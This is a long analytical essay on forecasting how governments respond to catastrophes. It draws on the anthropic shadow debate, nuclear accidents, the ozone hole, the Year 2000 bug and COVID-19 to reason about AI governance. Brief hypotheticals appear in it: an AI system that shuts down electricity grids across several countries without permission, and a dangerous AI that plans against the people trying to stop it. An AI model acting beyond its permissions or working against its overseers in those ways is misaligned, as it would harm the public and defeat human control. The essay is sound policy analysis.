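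Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this leads people to underestimate the most destructive natural events. Suppose that a giant volcanic eruption has a probability P of 50 per cent in each million years, and that humanity would survive one with a probability Q of 10 per cent. Picture 1,000 planets like Earth over one such period. On 500 of them nothing erupts. On the other 500 something does, and only 50 of those keep their people. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and on 50 of these, or 9 per cent, the inhabitants find an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. In general it exceeds the apparent one by a factor of

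(1 − P + PQ)/Q,

which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to end humanity.

They were writing mainly about volcanoes, asteroids and exploding stars. Baum and colleagues apply the idea to nuclear war and infer that the danger is higher than the history suggests. Even if the argument is sound, the correction for nuclear war should usually be small, because most nuclear wars would leave many survivors, including historians. If P stays at 50 per cent but Q is 90 per cent, the factor falls from 5.5 to about 1.06.

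Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument even for volcanoes. The calculation starts from a known risk and works out what record survivors will probably see, whereas a forecaster has the record and has to estimate the risk. Suppose there are 10,000 planets where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per period and 10,000 where it is 1 in 2, and that the chance of surviving an eruption (Q) is 10 per cent on all of them. After eleven periods, about 386 of the safer planets and about 5 of the more dangerous ones will have inhabitants whose record shows exactly one eruption. People with that record should therefore strongly favour the lower risk, which equals the frequency they observe. Survivors on dangerous planets do see misleadingly mild histories, but there are so few of them that, in Thomas's analysis, the two effects cancel.

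The dispute is about whether survival is evidence of safety. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This shows nothing about the diet, because the researcher chose people who had survived. If the researcher had chosen the ten when they were young, and all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence that the diet helps. Believers in the anthropic shadow think humanity is like the first group, because the universe may contain so many planets that someone survives however high the risk, and only the lucky survivors can consider the question.

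Thomas responds by imagining an observer on Mars, Jill, who studies Earth's record of eruptions but is in no danger from them. She can treat a long quiet period as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything she knows about the eruptions. They differ only in who they are, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, but Thomas thinks he should reason from the evidence he has, regardless of whether he could have had other evidence.

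Others have reached the same conclusion by different routes. *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette: a player who is still alive can conclude that the gun is more likely to be the safer of two, at least if there is only one world. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* starts from the self-sampling assumption, the rule that people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers. Thomas expects one step to stay controversial, which is matching beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations without first imagining that one doesn't know who one is. The Martian example still seems persuasive, since it would be odd for two people with the same geological data to need different statistics.

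If Ćirković and colleagues are right, forecasters can't use humanity's survival of past crises as evidence that it would survive a future one, and they need evidence that doesn't depend on survival. Astronomers can get such evidence for asteroids by counting the objects that cross Earth's path. The nearest equivalent for nuclear war is the rate of false alarms and weapons accidents, which is why the argument over B-59 and the Norwegian rocket matters so much. *A Pin and a Balloon* draws a more worrying conclusion from the anthropic shadow: people are more likely to live in a world where a catastrophe is overdue and a small human action could set it off.

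If Thomas is right, survival counts as ordinary evidence, and a forecaster can use the base rate with the usual caution about small samples. Fifty survived episodes would still be consistent with a 6 per cent risk in the next one. The result also applies to a danger that stays constant throughout the record, and Thomas notes that people have little evidence to use when a new technology could cause a new kind of catastrophe.

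Neither view changes the evidence on how governments respond very much, because most bad responses leave many people alive to record them. Historians can see that the Baruch Plan failed and that the hotline took 18 years, whatever the risk of extinction was in the meantime.

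## Nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and the conditions for a treaty

The hotline and the test ban followed a crisis over weapons. Civil nuclear power had three serious accidents between 1979 and 2011, all after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded, and governments responded differently each time. The ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985, is a useful fourth case. Binding treaties followed two of these four events, so a forecaster who knew nothing else could only give even odds of a treaty after the next one. Several researchers think the circumstances of each event allow a better forecast.

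### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. Part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The US regulator still calls it the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nuclear Compensation Convention Takes Effect* (2015).

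After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission, and the regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but the accident had harmed nobody abroad, and the United States could correct its failings alone.

The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly asked the IAEA to convene a group to prepare a treaty on nuclear safety and mutual help, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Officials expected the negotiations to take a long time, so experts first wrote advisory guidelines that could later serve as the basis for a treaty. The IAEA issued one set on emergency assistance in 1984 and another on reporting accidents in 1985.

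On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test with most of the control rods withdrawn and some safety systems switched off. The power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. By then radiation had spread over much of Europe.

This time governments moved quickly. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* reports that experts from 62 countries drafted two treaties within five weeks. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires states to give notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the other sets out how states request and provide help. The drafters worked from the guidelines of 1984 and 1985, so Three Mile Island contributed to the treaties that followed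 Chernobyl.

The treaties were adopted quickly, but they were weak. In the OECD and IAEA volume, the lawyer Norbert Pelzer notes that under the first treaty, the country where an accident happens decides whether the release could affect safety in other countries. Soviet officials had claimed that the Chernobyl release did not, so they could probably have kept quiet under the treaty too. Pelzer concludes that it binds "the willing only". The second treaty obliges nobody to give help or accept it. Delegates also set aside proposals to cover weapons accidents and smaller reactor accidents, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

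Neither treaty dealt with preventing accidents. *Nuclear Power Safety*, by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reports that many countries, including the United States, opposed compulsory safety standards as an infringement of sovereignty. Compliance was still voluntary in 1991, according to a later GAO report also titled *Nuclear Power Safety*. Governments adopted a binding convention on reactor safety in 1994, but it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. A prediction in 1986 that governments would act would have come true within months, but a prediction that they would act to prevent the next accident would have taken eight years to come true, and then only in part.

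### Fukushima and the ozone hole

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents with the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. Yet the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. The plan's legal section mainly emphasised carrying out existing treaties, according to the IAEA's *International Legal Instruments Corroborate Liability, Safety Regimes*.

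Much of the fallout from Fukushima drifted over the Pacific, and no other country suffered contamination on the scale seen after Chernobyl in 1986. Governments had also filled the most obvious gap in the law by creating a duty to warn neighbours. Those that wanted tougher rules could not persuade the rest, and in 2015 a Swiss proposal to amend the safety convention ended in another non-binding declaration. However, a compensation treaty adopted in 1997 took effect the same year, after Japan joined. Counting only new treaties therefore understates the response to Fukushima, and would do the same for any accident in a field that already has treaties.

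In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers resisted wider limits for years.

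In March 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade.

The protocol came thirteen years after the first warning but just over two years after the discovery of the hole. By then the United Nations Environment Programme had been running talks for years. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had come to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing and supported a strong treaty. The protocol restricted trade with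 countries that stayed out and let members tighten the limits later, which they did. Members have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of such timing in a 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda in Washington. He described three largely separate streams. In one, events draw officials' attention to problems. In another, specialists develop proposals, often for years and with no crisis in mind. The third is politics, including elections, public moods and pressure from interest groups. A major change becomes possible when the three come together, a moment he called a policy window. People he called policy entrepreneurs, who have usually been promoting a proposal for some time, then present it as the answer to the new problem before attention moves on.

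After Three Mile Island there was a visible problem, but no treaty text and little political demand for a treaty. After Chernobyl the IAEA had its guidelines, western governments wanted to reassure voters about nuclear power, and the Soviet leadership had reasons to appear open. The theory also helps to explain why governments then adopted the notification treaty, which had a draft ready, but not a safety treaty. Blix thought that some safety standards could become binding minimum rules, but GAO notes that nobody had made a specific proposal. American opposition would have been an obstacle to a safety treaty even if a draft had existed.

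Kingdon studied health and transport policy in one country. A treaty needs policy windows to open in many countries at about the same time, so treaties should be rarer than domestic reforms. The theory also includes no estimate of how often the streams meet, so a forecaster can use it to decide what to check but not to work out a probability.

### Two comparisons made for AI

A comparison published in 2025 applied Kingdon's theory to warning shots from AI. It appeared in a newsletter on AI and geopolitics that Reletter's *The Option Space* profiles, and drew mainly on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and the pandemic. It concluded that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions already hold:

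- an established body has the expertise and standing to bring governments together;
- the cause of the harm is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the main governments' political incentives point the same way;
- a workable solution is ready.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, uses the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the pandemic as its examples of past crises. Its chapter on them names four factors. Leaders have to present the event as a shared crisis. Someone needs recognised authority to make quick decisions, and legal or institutional routes for carrying them out must already exist. The incentives of the main parties must also stay aligned long enough to make the reforms last.

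WannaCry was malicious software that encrypted a computer's files so that the attackers could demand payment to release them. In May 2017 it spread through a known flaw, infecting more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. An independent researcher halted the spread on the first evening by registering a domain name that the program checked. Governments later blamed hackers linked to North Korea.

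Britain responded by centralising its handling of cyber emergencies. Wilkinson and colleagues credit this to the technical reputation of the National Cyber Security Centre, which was only months old, and to the attack being limited enough for experts to handle informally. Internationally, the attack clarified some norms, such as the view that hospitals should not be attacked, but produced few new rules. They attribute the small number of new rules to the fact that no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

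That explanation is plausible, but governments may also have lacked a shared incentive to act. WannaCry spread using a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret. Powerful governments collect software flaws for their own use, so they might have resisted strict international rules even if a suitable institution had existed to write them. We cannot tell from one attack whether the missing institution or the lack of shared incentives mattered more.

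Wilkinson and colleagues also end the chapter with a somewhat different list of conditions from the one they start with. They conclude that crises are most likely to bring lasting reform when they hurt all major powers equally. Chernobyl contaminated the Soviet Union and much of Europe and barely touched the United States, yet they treat it as one of their leading examples of a crisis that produced rules. The pandemic hurt every major power, and it is their leading example of failure.

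### Base rates for cases that share the conditions

If conditions like these influence what governments do, a forecaster should use the base rate among crises that meet them instead of the median of all crises. Suppose historians had records of 200 international crises (all figures here are invented). Twenty met at least four of the newsletter's five conditions, and 12 of those led to a binding treaty. Only 4 of the other 180 did.

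The base rate is 8 per cent (16 in 200) for the whole set, where the typical outcome is no treaty, and 60 per cent for the smaller group, where the typical outcome is a treaty. One way to compare the two methods is by the average squared error of their forecasts, counting a treaty as 1 and no treaty as 0. Forecasting 8 per cent every time gives an average of 0.074. Forecasting 60 per cent for the smaller group and 2 per cent for the rest gives 0.044, about 40 per cent less.

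The newsletter's comparison opens with a hypothetical accident in which an AI system, acting without permission, shuts down electricity grids in several countries for a week before anyone contains it. The table uses this accident as a test case and scores it beside the four real events, again giving half a point for a partial match. The scores are rough judgements and do not come from the newsletter's comparison.

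| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Ozone hole | AI accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established body | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Clear cause | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Harm across borders | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Aligned politics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solution ready | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| **Total** | **2** | **5** | **3** | **4½** | **2½** |
| Result | Domestic reform and guidelines | Two treaties | Non-binding plan | Treaty with binding cuts | – |

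The ozone hole gets only half a point for a clear cause because governments signed the protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole. Researchers announced strong evidence from aircraft measurements two weeks after the signing.

AI has some international institutions, but nothing like the IAEA. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and describes China's ambition to build an alternative structure. After a blackout, investigators might disagree about whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or someone who had tampered with it.

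Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. They add that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a possible treaty, but acknowledges that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. DuPont could hope to sell a substitute for CFCs, but AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable AI.

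The accident's total of 2½ puts it between Three Mile Island and Fukushima, which suggests guidelines or a voluntary plan instead of a treaty. But the zero for politics describes governments before the accident, and a week without electricity might change their minds. If it did, and if investigators could also identify the cause, the total would rise to 4. A forecaster who saw a 30 per cent chance of this would estimate the probability of a treaty, using the invented base rates, as

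(0.3 × 0.60) + (0.7 × 0.02) = 0.19.

This is more than twice the base rate for all 200 crises, although a treaty remains unlikely.

Fear might also push governments in the wrong direction. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay that calls for a halt to the development of more capable general AI, lists eight criteria of its own. One is backlash, meaning that the event must turn people against further AI development. The essay argues that a cyberattack on essential services would probably increase demand for AI to defend them. A pandemic created with AI's help could likewise become a reason to speed up medical AI, and investigators might never learn that AI had been involved. Chernobyl did not create a similar demand for nuclear power, since nobody proposed more reactors as protection against fallout.

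### How far to trust the conditions

The scores separate the two treaty cases from the other two perfectly, but that is weak evidence because people found the conditions by studying these same events. Suppose that a researcher considers 20 possible conditions that have nothing to do with treaties, and that each is equally likely to be present or absent in any case. The chance that a particular one matches the results of all four events is (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

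1 − (15/16)^20 = 0.72.

With so few cases, anyone who searches hard enough will usually find a pattern, even if none exists. The nuclear accidents are also not independent cases. The guidelines written after the first accident became the treaties that followed the second, and those treaties reduced the need for new ones after the third.

Political alignment is especially easy to judge with hindsight. In April 1986, during the Cold War and with Moscow concealing the accident, a careful forecaster might well have given Chernobyl no points for it. Chernobyl gets a full point in the table mainly because governments later signed treaties. Without the political alignment row, the ozone hole, which led to a treaty, scores 3½, and Fukushima, which led to a voluntary plan, scores 3. A single disputed half point could erase that difference.

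A better test would use events that played no part in drawing up the list, such as the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Radioactive fallout crossed borders and had a known source, and five years of talks had produced proposals, but three governments wrote the treaty without relying on a standing body to convene them. An established institution may therefore help without being necessary. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) provides another case. When a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, the cause was clear but no physical harm crossed borders. China criminalised the practice, and the World Health Organization started work on global guidelines. The lack of a treaty fits the conditions, although "no treaty" would have been a safe forecast for almost any event.

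To calculate real base rates, researchers would also need to count crises that attracted little attention. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989, and foreign governments that did not know about it had no policy window in which to respond. The GW commentary distinguishes such failures to detect a danger from failures to act on a known one, and Kingdon's theory applies mainly to failures to act.

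Less dramatic incidents would also be useful, because they could show how often warnings lead to no action. The IAEA began collecting reports of safety incidents at reactors in 1983, but GAO found that the reports were not available to the public. With access to such reports, researchers could test the five conditions the same way as MIRI's six features, by scoring each incident without knowing what governments did. Until someone does this, the conditions are better used to adjust a forecast than to produce one.

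### The Year 2000 bug

Lists of crises tend to miss successful prevention, and the Year 2000 computer bug is a disputed example. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would get minus 60. Engineers feared failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent an estimated several hundred billion dollars finding and correcting the fault, and an international centre with World Bank funding helped national coordinators share information. They did this without a treaty or a preceding disaster, and they had a fixed deadline.

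Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. No major service collapsed, though there were some failures, including a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Institutions may have dealt with a serious threat in time, or the threat may have been small and much of the money wasted.

The quiet New Year is weak evidence for either interpretation, because it was likely under both. Suppose a historian starts with even odds and thinks a quiet night had a 90 per cent chance if the danger was serious and the repairs worked, and a 95 per cent chance if the danger was never serious. After the quiet night, the probability of the first interpretation falls only from 50 to 49 per cent.

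Comparisons between countries are more informative. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia prepared later and spent much less than the United States or Britain, yet had few serious problems. Defenders of the effort reply that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from fixes foreign software companies had already made. Both sides may be partly right, since some repairs may have been essential and others excessive. The best evidence is in the records of tests in which engineers set the clocks forward on uncorrected programs, because these show which systems would have failed.

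## COVID-19 and the opposite lessons drawn from it

Most governments prepared far less for a pandemic than for the Year 2000 bug. They knew the exact date on which the bug would strike, but only that another pandemic would come at some point. COVID-19 killed millions of people, governments shut down whole countries, and scientists produced vaccines faster than ever before. Writers on AI have cited the pandemic as evidence that governments ignore new dangers until it is too late, and also as evidence that they will accept almost any sacrifice to contain one.

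### What governments did and when

The United States confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020. China locked down Wuhan three days later, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Most Western governments waited until March to restrict daily life. On 16 March, Britain advised people to avoid contact with others, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. By early April, roughly half of the world's population was under orders or official advice to stay at home.

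Britain's official inquiry reported on these decisions in November 2025. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says the country's four governments repeatedly did "too little, too late". Modelling suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The British Medical Association's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* puts this at 48 per cent of deaths in the first wave, which would mean the week's delay nearly doubled them. The Inquiry rejected criticism that the lockdown itself was wrong. It concluded that governments had no acceptable alternative by 23 March, but that earlier restrictions might have made a compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

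In the United States, the worst early failure was in testing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, gave the job of developing a test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and no written procedures for making test kits. The lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. According to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), a report by the Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general, CDC sent out kits before it had finished checking their quality. Some public laboratories could not get them to work, and CDC never established whether the cause was contamination or a mistake in the process. It supplied a working kit in late February 2020.

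Hospitals could not use their own tests in the meantime without an emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and for weeks only CDC's test had one. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) found that FDA had expected CDC's test to meet the country's early needs and was slow to realise that it did not. On 29 February, FDA loosened its rules, which had been too strict, and let qualified laboratories start using their own tests while they applied for authorisation. It had authorised more than 100 tests by the end of May, but the looser rules also let some poor tests onto the market.

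Vaccine development went much better. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and in December Britain became the first country to approve a fully tested vaccine. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Governments helped by paying for doses and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

### How far countries differed

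WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) puts excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier trends) at 22.1 million between 2020 and 2023. Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths over the same period. Excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021, although vaccines already existed.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024*, estimated excess deaths in 34 mostly rich countries, counting the parts of the United Kingdom separately. The table shows a selection.

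| Country | Excess deaths per 100,000 people, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|
| New Zealand (best) | −21 |
| Denmark | 26 |
| Australia | 81 |
| Sweden | 131 |
| Median of the 34 | About 270 |
| United States | 405 |
| Italy | 443 |
| Bulgaria (worst) | 1,070 |

New Zealand's negative figure means fewer people died there than expected. The median country had about 290 more deaths per 100,000 than New Zealand and 800 fewer than Bulgaria. Just over half of the countries fell between Canada, at 142, and Italy. The United States, with about 330 million people, would have had roughly 450,000 fewer excess deaths at the median rate.

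But the distribution does not have a fat tail. Its mean, 311, is only 15 per cent above the median, whereas the mean death toll in Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics was about 64 times the median. Someone who predicted the median for a randomly chosen rich country would have been wrong by a few hundred deaths per 100,000, while a prediction in 2019 that the next epidemic would kill the median number of people, 76,000, would have been too low by a factor of nearly 300. In these data, death tolls varied far more from one epidemic to the next than death rates did among rich countries facing the same virus.

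Chen and colleagues cover few middle-income countries, which limits this conclusion. An older WHO estimate, summarised in Global Issues' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* (2022), attributed 81 per cent of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 to middle-income countries. WHO (2026) also reports that only a third of countries have high-quality data on deaths.

Excess deaths are also an imperfect measure of how well governments did. They depend on a population's age and health as well as on policy. Sweden never ordered its people to stay at home, yet it did better than the median, though not as well as Denmark or Norway. Some of the best results are partly due to deaths being delayed. Australia's figure, for example, rises from 81 to 158 if the count continues to the end of 2024. Excess deaths don't measure the harm from closing schools and borders, which some critics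 of Australia's policy consider larger than the benefit.

In later discussions on LessWrong, some people pointed to Taiwan and New Zealand as proof that people can respond competently. Sceptics replied that Taiwan had learned from SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, and that masks and border controls are simple compared with any measure against dangerous AI, which, unlike a virus, might plan against the people trying to stop it.

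Even if many governments could handle AI well, their successes might not add up. New Zealand could protect its own people while other countries failed. If one careless country could release an AI system that harmed everyone, the worst response would matter more than the median. Suppose that ten governments each have an 80 per cent chance of responding well, independently of one another. The chance that all ten do so is

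0.8^10 = 0.11.

Vaccines had the opposite property, because one success could help everyone. If ten teams each had only a 20 per cent chance of making a good vaccine, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89.

The same spread of competence can therefore produce a very good or a very bad result for the world, depending on whether one success is enough or everyone must succeed.

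### What changed afterwards

In a September 2021 discussion that he later published with Bensinger and Tallinn, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that COVID-19 had killed 600,000 Americans and "our institutions changed very little in response". He noted that members of Congress had not treated it as a warning shot for a worse pandemic. He expected that after an AI catastrophe, agencies might demand bigger budgets and more power, as they did after the 11 September 2001 attacks, without doing anything that reduced the danger.

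Events since then mostly support him on preparedness, though governments have taken some action. The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. It left the hardest subject, how countries would share samples of new pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to an annex that members had to finish before any country could sign. The United States had announced that it was leaving WHO before the agreement was adopted.

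The American failure with COVID-19 tests was a domestic problem, which should have made it easier to correct. But in May 2026, a public database still listed as open a recommendation from the HHS Office of Inspector General that CDC write procedures for developing test kits. CDC had told the auditors that it was already making changes, so some of the remaining work may have been paperwork.

Governments also did little about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Some scientists think such work may have started the pandemic. The United States paused funding for some of it from 2014 to 2017, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding until a new policy was ready, but neither measure banned the research worldwide.

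### Krakovna's case for pessimism

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that the pandemic was a bad sign for a slow takeoff. She used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent in recent decades. People would therefore notice dramatic change before the most powerful systems arrived. In principle, they could learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem was serious. Krakovna argued that institutions had the same opportunities during the pandemic and that most wasted them.

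She used SARS to discuss learning from experience. Health officials drew useful lessons from it but failed to extend them to a virus with different properties, and general AI might likewise differ from the weaker systems people had practised on. She wrongly listed higher virulence among the new virus's differences, since SARS killed about one in ten known patients and COVID-19 far fewer, but her broader point still holds. She also mentioned a more important difference, which was that people without symptoms could spread COVID-19. Isolating the sick was therefore not enough, though it had worked well against SARS.

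Krakovna's second point was that governments failed to act on warning signs. Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western governments had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment and expand testing while the epidemic spread in China. Since governments failed even though the precautions were cheap and the danger was familiar, she saw little reason to expect a better response to a danger as unfamiliar as general AI.

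Consensus about the virus came late, and in March 2020 people were still dismissing it as no worse than flu. Anyone who acted in time had to act before most people agreed, and risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same pattern with AI, because critics could dismiss each advance as not real AI until dangerous systems had arrived. She concluded that, without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

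In a later review of the post, she added more failures. The British government delayed action against the Alpha variant because it did not want to "cancel Christmas", and several countries banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading there. But she thought governments had generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on warnings like earlier ones. She also said the pandemic had changed her estimate of AI risk only slightly, because she had already expected little from institutions.

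### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, agreed that governments could have handled COVID-19 better but doubted that it was a good model of a slow takeoff. The pandemic raised new problems, such as shortages in every country at once, whereas he expected the causes of misaligned AI to stay much the same as systems became more powerful. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for the virus but would be quick enough for a problem that developed over years. Researchers could also study failures in weaker AI systems and prevent a dangerous one from operating, while nobody could stop new diseases from appearing.

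Raemon, another LessWrong writer, objected that governments had also failed at well-understood tasks. Shah agreed that this weakened his argument about new problems but not the rest of his case. Krakovna replied that planners could have foreseen the shortage of protective equipment, and that safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals would prevent some pandemics.

How quickly governments responded depends on when one starts counting. Krakovna compared the response in 2020 to a takeoff lasting months, and the years of preparation before 2020 to a slow takeoff. If those earlier years count, governments had many years of warnings rather than two months, and still lacked masks and tests. Shah himself noted that a slow takeoff might never produce the kind of sudden crisis that made governments act quickly in March.

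Shah then made a remark that anticipated the slow-takeoff post by two years. He said that humanity had reduced COVID-19 deaths to a fraction of what they could have been, so someone taking an extreme outside view should predict that people would prevent the worst effects of AI and suffer some bad ones, but would not go extinct. He did not accept this reasoning, but offered it in reply to people who argued that civilisation's many failures showed it would fail at alignment too.

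Humanity's survival of COVID-19 is useless as evidence about whether institutions can stop something capable of killing everyone. If an unchecked virus had infected 80 per cent of the world's 7.8 billion people and killed 0.6 per cent of those infected, about 37 million would have died. On these assumptions, the 22.1 million excess deaths are 59 per cent of the worst case, so the reduction was real but modest. More importantly, over 99 per cent of humanity would have survived even if no government had done anything.

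Shah's own hope rested instead on coordination. He thought people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible, so he put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80 per cent, and probably below 50. Noosphere89 later used the same pandemic to argue that readers should discount this kind of agreement.

### The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed governments with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in a published written conversation. The best example of cooperation Yudkowsky could offer was the American and Soviet effort to avoid nuclear war, including the hotline. He treated this as the most that governments might achieve on AI, and doubted that today's governments could repeat it.

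His default forecast of how governments would react to AGI was "They don't." He thought any given government was more than 50 per cent likely to prepare no better for AGI than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020 or mortgage defaults before 2007. If a government did react, he expected it to do "exactly the wrong thing, in some unpredictable specific way". His example was the FDA preventing hospitals from using their own COVID-19 tests.

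Ngo replied that someone could instead conclude from the same episode that governments are very willing to restrict new technologies, even at enormous expense, when there is a small risk of great harm. If so, they might restrict AI as well.

Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. In his view, Ngo had taken a massive failure and found "exactly the right abstract gloss" to make success sound likely next time. He also argued that the description was wrong. The FDA was not restricting a novel technology, because the hospitals' methods were well established, and the shortage of tests did much more harm than a few wrong results would have done. A government that cautious about risky technology, he said, would have joined an effective worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, and no such ban existed.

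Ngo said that he was showing that Yudkowsky had picked out pessimistic interpretations, not making a forecast. He asked what could have led anyone to predict that many countries would impose unprecedentedly severe lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted them and had expected the virus to spread through the whole population. This is a significant concession, because his rule had failed to predict the largest action governments took.

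Ngo defended his reading again in a later comment, arguing that strong forces oppose technological progress and have held back nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering. He did not infer that governments would ban every such technology, or even the most dangerous ones. He noted that opponents of gain-of-function research had won a ban, but it had not lasted. He was open to arguments that the pandemic was poor evidence about opposition to AI, but thought people had to make those arguments instead of treating his reading as absurd.

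Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed less than their tone suggests. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy was the obstacle. He said much the same about building houses. He therefore agreed with Ngo that governments obstruct useful technology, and disputed only whether they would obstruct dangerous technology.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the conditions governments would face. Ngo asked whether the hotline would still be the upper bound after a decade that brought a century's worth of change and made people ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect such a period before AGI. If there is one, governments may have seen several warning shots by the time AGI arrives, and how governments acted in 2020 will be a less reliable guide to how they will respond.

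### One event under several descriptions

Disputes about the 2008 financial crisis concerned which past case to compare with AI. With COVID-19, Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing the same case, and often the same decision within it, but described it in different general terms. The table lists some descriptions that fit at least part of the record.

| Description | Supporting evidence | Forecast for AI |
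|---|---|---|
| Governments neglect a danger that experts foresee | Shortages of tests and masks in early 2020 | No useful rules before a disaster |
| Regulators enforce ordinary rules even when an emergency makes them harmful | FDA's limits on hospital tests | Rules that obstruct safety work |
| Governments restrict new technology at great cost | FDA's limits on hospital tests | Strict limits on AI |
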